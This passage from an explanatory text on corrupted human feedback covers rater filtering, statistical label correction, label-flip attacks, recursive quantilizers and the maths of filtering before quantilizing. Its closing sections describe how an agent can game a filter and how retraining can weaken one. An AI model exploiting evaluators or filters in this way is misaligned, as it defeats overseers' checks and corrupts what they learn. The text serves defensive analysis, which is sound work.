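All three methods worked best, if at all, when they removed very few people. On the harmful-language data, MACE and simple agreement identified spammers most accurately when they removed 2 to 4 per cent of raters. On the survey, no method did better than removing nobody. When more than about 5 per cent of raters were removed, every method moved the average answers further from those of the genuine raters, because it removed people with minority opinions along with the spammers.

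A 5 per cent limit on removing raters would leave most of the spammers in the harmful-language data. It allows six people to be removed, and even if all six were spammers, 13 of the remaining 117 raters, or 11 per cent, would still be spammers.

The methods did well on artificial spammers who answered at random. But most real spammers gave answers much like everyone else's, and those who stood out were usually too predictable. Someone who always picks the most common answer agrees with other people fairly often, so a filter based on agreement tends to keep them, while it may remove the one careful rater who noticed a flaw the others missed.

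Fleisig and colleagues chose tasks where they wanted to preserve differences of opinion, so the 5 per cent figure may not apply to questions with a single right answer. They found only two suitable datasets among the 22 they considered. They suggest also using evidence such as how long a rater spent on the task.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, recommend comparing each rater's answers with that rater's other answers instead of with other raters' answers. People often answer survey questions on which they have no real opinion, and may answer differently when the question is repeated or reworded. Removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. These changes do not prove that the new verdicts were better.

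A consistency check is also better at removing noise than corruption. A careful liar will pass every time, and so will a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the designers meant something else.

### Correcting labels instead of discarding them

Developers who train a reward model on comparisons between answers must also decide what to do about doubtful labels. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes an experiment that shows what can happen if they do nothing. Researchers reversed a random share of the comparisons in HH-RLHF, a public collection, and trained reward models on the result. Reversing about 16 per cent of the labels halved the gap between the average scores of preferred and rejected answers for a model with 86 million parameters. For a model with 2 billion parameters, halving the gap took about 33 per cent. The models' accuracy at picking the preferred answer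 did not fall in step with this gap, so a developer who checked only accuracy could miss the damage.

Reversing half the labels left no information about preferences, yet the scores tended to rise with the length of the answer. The correlation was 0.39, compared with 0.16 for clean data. Random mistakes by raters had thus become a systematic error in the reports, and an agent that selected by those reports would favour long answers.

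Real datasets may contain many doubtful labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) classifies 3.6 per cent of the labels in HelpSteer as noisy, 39 per cent in HH-RLHF and 48 per cent in SHP. At 48 per cent, the labels match the paper's standard only slightly more often than coin tosses would. At least some of that disagreement may come from different tastes.

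Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, correct the labels statistically. Their method deals with answers that raters mark simply as good (1) or bad (0). For each answer, let a be the chance that a rater would mark it bad if it were really good, and b the chance that a rater would mark it good if it were really bad. The method replaces the label r with

(r − b)/(1 − a − b)

Suppose a = 0.1 and b = 0.2. A label of 1 then counts as about 1.14 and a label of 0 as about −0.29. A good answer is labelled 1 in 90 per cent of cases and 0 in the other 10 per cent, so its average is 1. A bad answer is labelled 1 in 20 per cent of cases and 0 in the other 80 per cent, so its average is 0. The errors cancel out on average without the developer discarding any labels.

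The noisy labels alone don't determine a and b, so the method also needs a small set of clean labels, for instance from experts. A model learns to predict a and b for each answer so that the corrected labels resemble the clean labels of similar answers. Earlier methods usually assumed the same error rates for all answers, although raters are much more likely to disagree about delicate advice than about a meeting booked for the wrong time. In the experiments, reward models trained with this correction did better than those trained with competing methods.

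The correction becomes unstable as a + b approaches 1. If both are 0.45, a label of 1 counts as 5.5 and a label of 0 counts as −4.5, so the method needs far more labels before the errors average out. If an attacker gets raters to approve every answer of a certain kind, then a = 0 and b = 1, and the formula divides by zero. The labels for those answers contain no information, so only trusted labels can help.

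Attackers can also choose which labels to reverse. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* compares two kinds of attack on language models that learn from a fixed set of comparisons. An attacker who can only add comparisons may need a great many, but one who selects which existing comparisons to reverse can steer the model with a small subset. The paper proposes training designed to withstand reversals up to a set limit, so the developer must be able to estimate how many labels an attacker could reverse.

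### Feedback that is never certain

Clean labels and trusted curators can be wrong too. Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, asked in *Learning Normativity* (2020) how an agent could learn if every piece of feedback were open to doubt, including feedback about how to interpret feedback.

An agent can partly protect itself against corrupted reports by treating each report as evidence of limited strength. Suppose a favourable report is nine times as likely for a good action as for a bad one. An agent that starts with even odds will then give the action a 90 per cent probability of being good. Two independent unfavourable reports of the same strength would lower this to 10 per cent, whereas an agent that had accepted the first report as certain could never change its mind.

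Demski also wanted the agent to learn what feedback means. It might discover that a person's ratings are less reliable just before lunch, or that "weird" sometimes means "unusual" and sometimes "bad". But an agent that is free to reinterpret feedback could explain away any criticism. Demski's proposed solution, which *Recursive Quantilizers II* (2020) revises, is to quantilize over whole question-answering systems. Such a system can answer ordinary questions, and can also propose a way of scoring other systems and a safe base distribution of systems to choose from. The process works as follows:

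1. People supply an initial base distribution of systems and an initial score, which takes their feedback literally.
2. A quantilizer uses these to produce a new distribution of systems.
3. Two systems drawn independently from the new distribution supply the next score and the next base distribution, and the quantilizer runs again.
4. The process repeats until another round makes no difference.

People can always influence the result because their literal feedback determines the first round. Later systems may interpret the same feedback more intelligently, and another system judges each one and may detect different mistakes. In practice, developers would train a less compute-intensive model to approximate the distribution after each round.

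Demski had serious doubts about the proposal. If a share c of the initial systems would cause a catastrophe, one round limits the risk to c/q, but each further round can multiply it by 1/q, as in repeated retraining. One suggested remedy was to require each new system to have half its predecessor's chance of catastrophe. If this also halved the risk added by each round, the total risk over any number of rounds would be at most 2c/q. But earlier systems would have to estimate their successors' chances of catastrophe, and one bad estimate could spoil all the later rounds.

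Many systems may also have coherent but wrong values. If these are more common in the base distribution than good systems that fit people's feedback, c is larger than q and a quantilizer offers no protection. Demski later suggested starting with a system that already works and drawing only from small modifications of it. That requires a measure of "small" that excludes, for instance, a change that reverses the system's values. A commenter pointed out that the earliest feedback affects how the system interprets everything afterwards, so getting it right is especially important. Demski suspected that quantilizers might be the wrong starting point for this kind of learning.

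### Filtering before quantilizing

Suppose that 20 of a thousand equally likely plans are worthless but receive a report of 1, so ε is 2 per cent. The other 980 have honest reports and true values spread evenly from 0 to 1. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks a corrupted plan 20 per cent of the time.

Suppose a filter removes 80 per cent of the corrupted plans and 10 per cent of the honest ones. That leaves four corrupted plans and 882 honest ones. The corrupt share falls to 4/886, or 0.45 per cent. If the agent still draws from 100 plans, its chance of picking a corrupted one falls to 4 per cent.

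The agent must draw from slightly more than a tenth of the remaining plans to keep its original probability cap. If a filter keeps a share κ of γ, and the agent draws from the top fraction q of what remains, it can make a plan up to 1/(κq) times as likely as before. Drawing from a fraction q/κ restores the cap of 1/q. If the filter catches a share s of the corrupted plans, the chance of choosing one is then at most

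(1 − s) × ε/q

The honest plans that the filter removes do not appear in this formula, but they affect how good the agent's choices are. Of the 114 plans that the filter removes in the example, 98 are honest, even though it is eight times as likely to remove a corrupted plan as an honest one. It matters a great deal which honest plans these are:

| What the filter removes | Corrupt share afterwards | Chance of a corrupted choice | Average true value |
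|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | 20% | 0.77 |
| 16 corrupted plans and 98 honest ones at random | 0.45% | 4% | 0.91 |
| 16 corrupted plans and the 98 best honest ones | 0.45% | 4% | 0.82 |
| No corrupted plans and the 98 best honest ones | 2.2% | 20% | 0.69 |

The third row describes a realistic danger, since excellent plans are often unusual and a filter may mistake them for errors. In that case the filter is hardly worth using. The agent could also have reached an average of 0.82 without a filter by raising q to 0.2.

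### Optimising against the filter

In the last row, an attacker has designed the false reports to get past the filter. An agent can produce the same result without an attacker if it searches for plans whose reports are high and also pass the filter. The filter is then part of the proxy score, and the agent can exploit its mistakes just as it can exploit the evaluator's.

Even a very good filter is much safer when combined with limited selection. If a filter catches 19 of the 20 corrupted plans in the example, the remaining one still has the highest report, so a maximiser always picks it. A quantilizer that draws from 100 plans picks it 1 per cent of the time.

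Using several filters helps only if they miss different corrupted plans. Two independent filters that each catch 80 per cent of corrupted plans together let through 4 per cent, or fewer than one of the 20 on average. If both rely on agreement with the majority, they may miss the same four plans, and the second filter would then only discard more honest plans.

A quantilizer with a fixed γ does not learn to evade the filter. The filter gives less protection if developers retrain γ on actions that passed it, because this training removes the kinds of corruption the filter can detect and may reinforce the others. This happened to the booking assistant that Williams and colleagues trained on filtered conversations. A catch rate measured before such training may be much higher than the rate afterwards.

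One safeguard is to keep some checks out of both training and selection, as Steinhardt's curator does by rating random items after everyone else has finished. Suppose experts thoroughly examine a random half of an agent's chosen plans before it carries them out. If the experts can reliably recognise corrupted plans, they will stop half of them, however those plans got past the filter. In the example, this would lower the chance of carrying out a corrupted plan from 4 to 2 per cent. The agent cannot avoid the check by choosing a different kind of plan.
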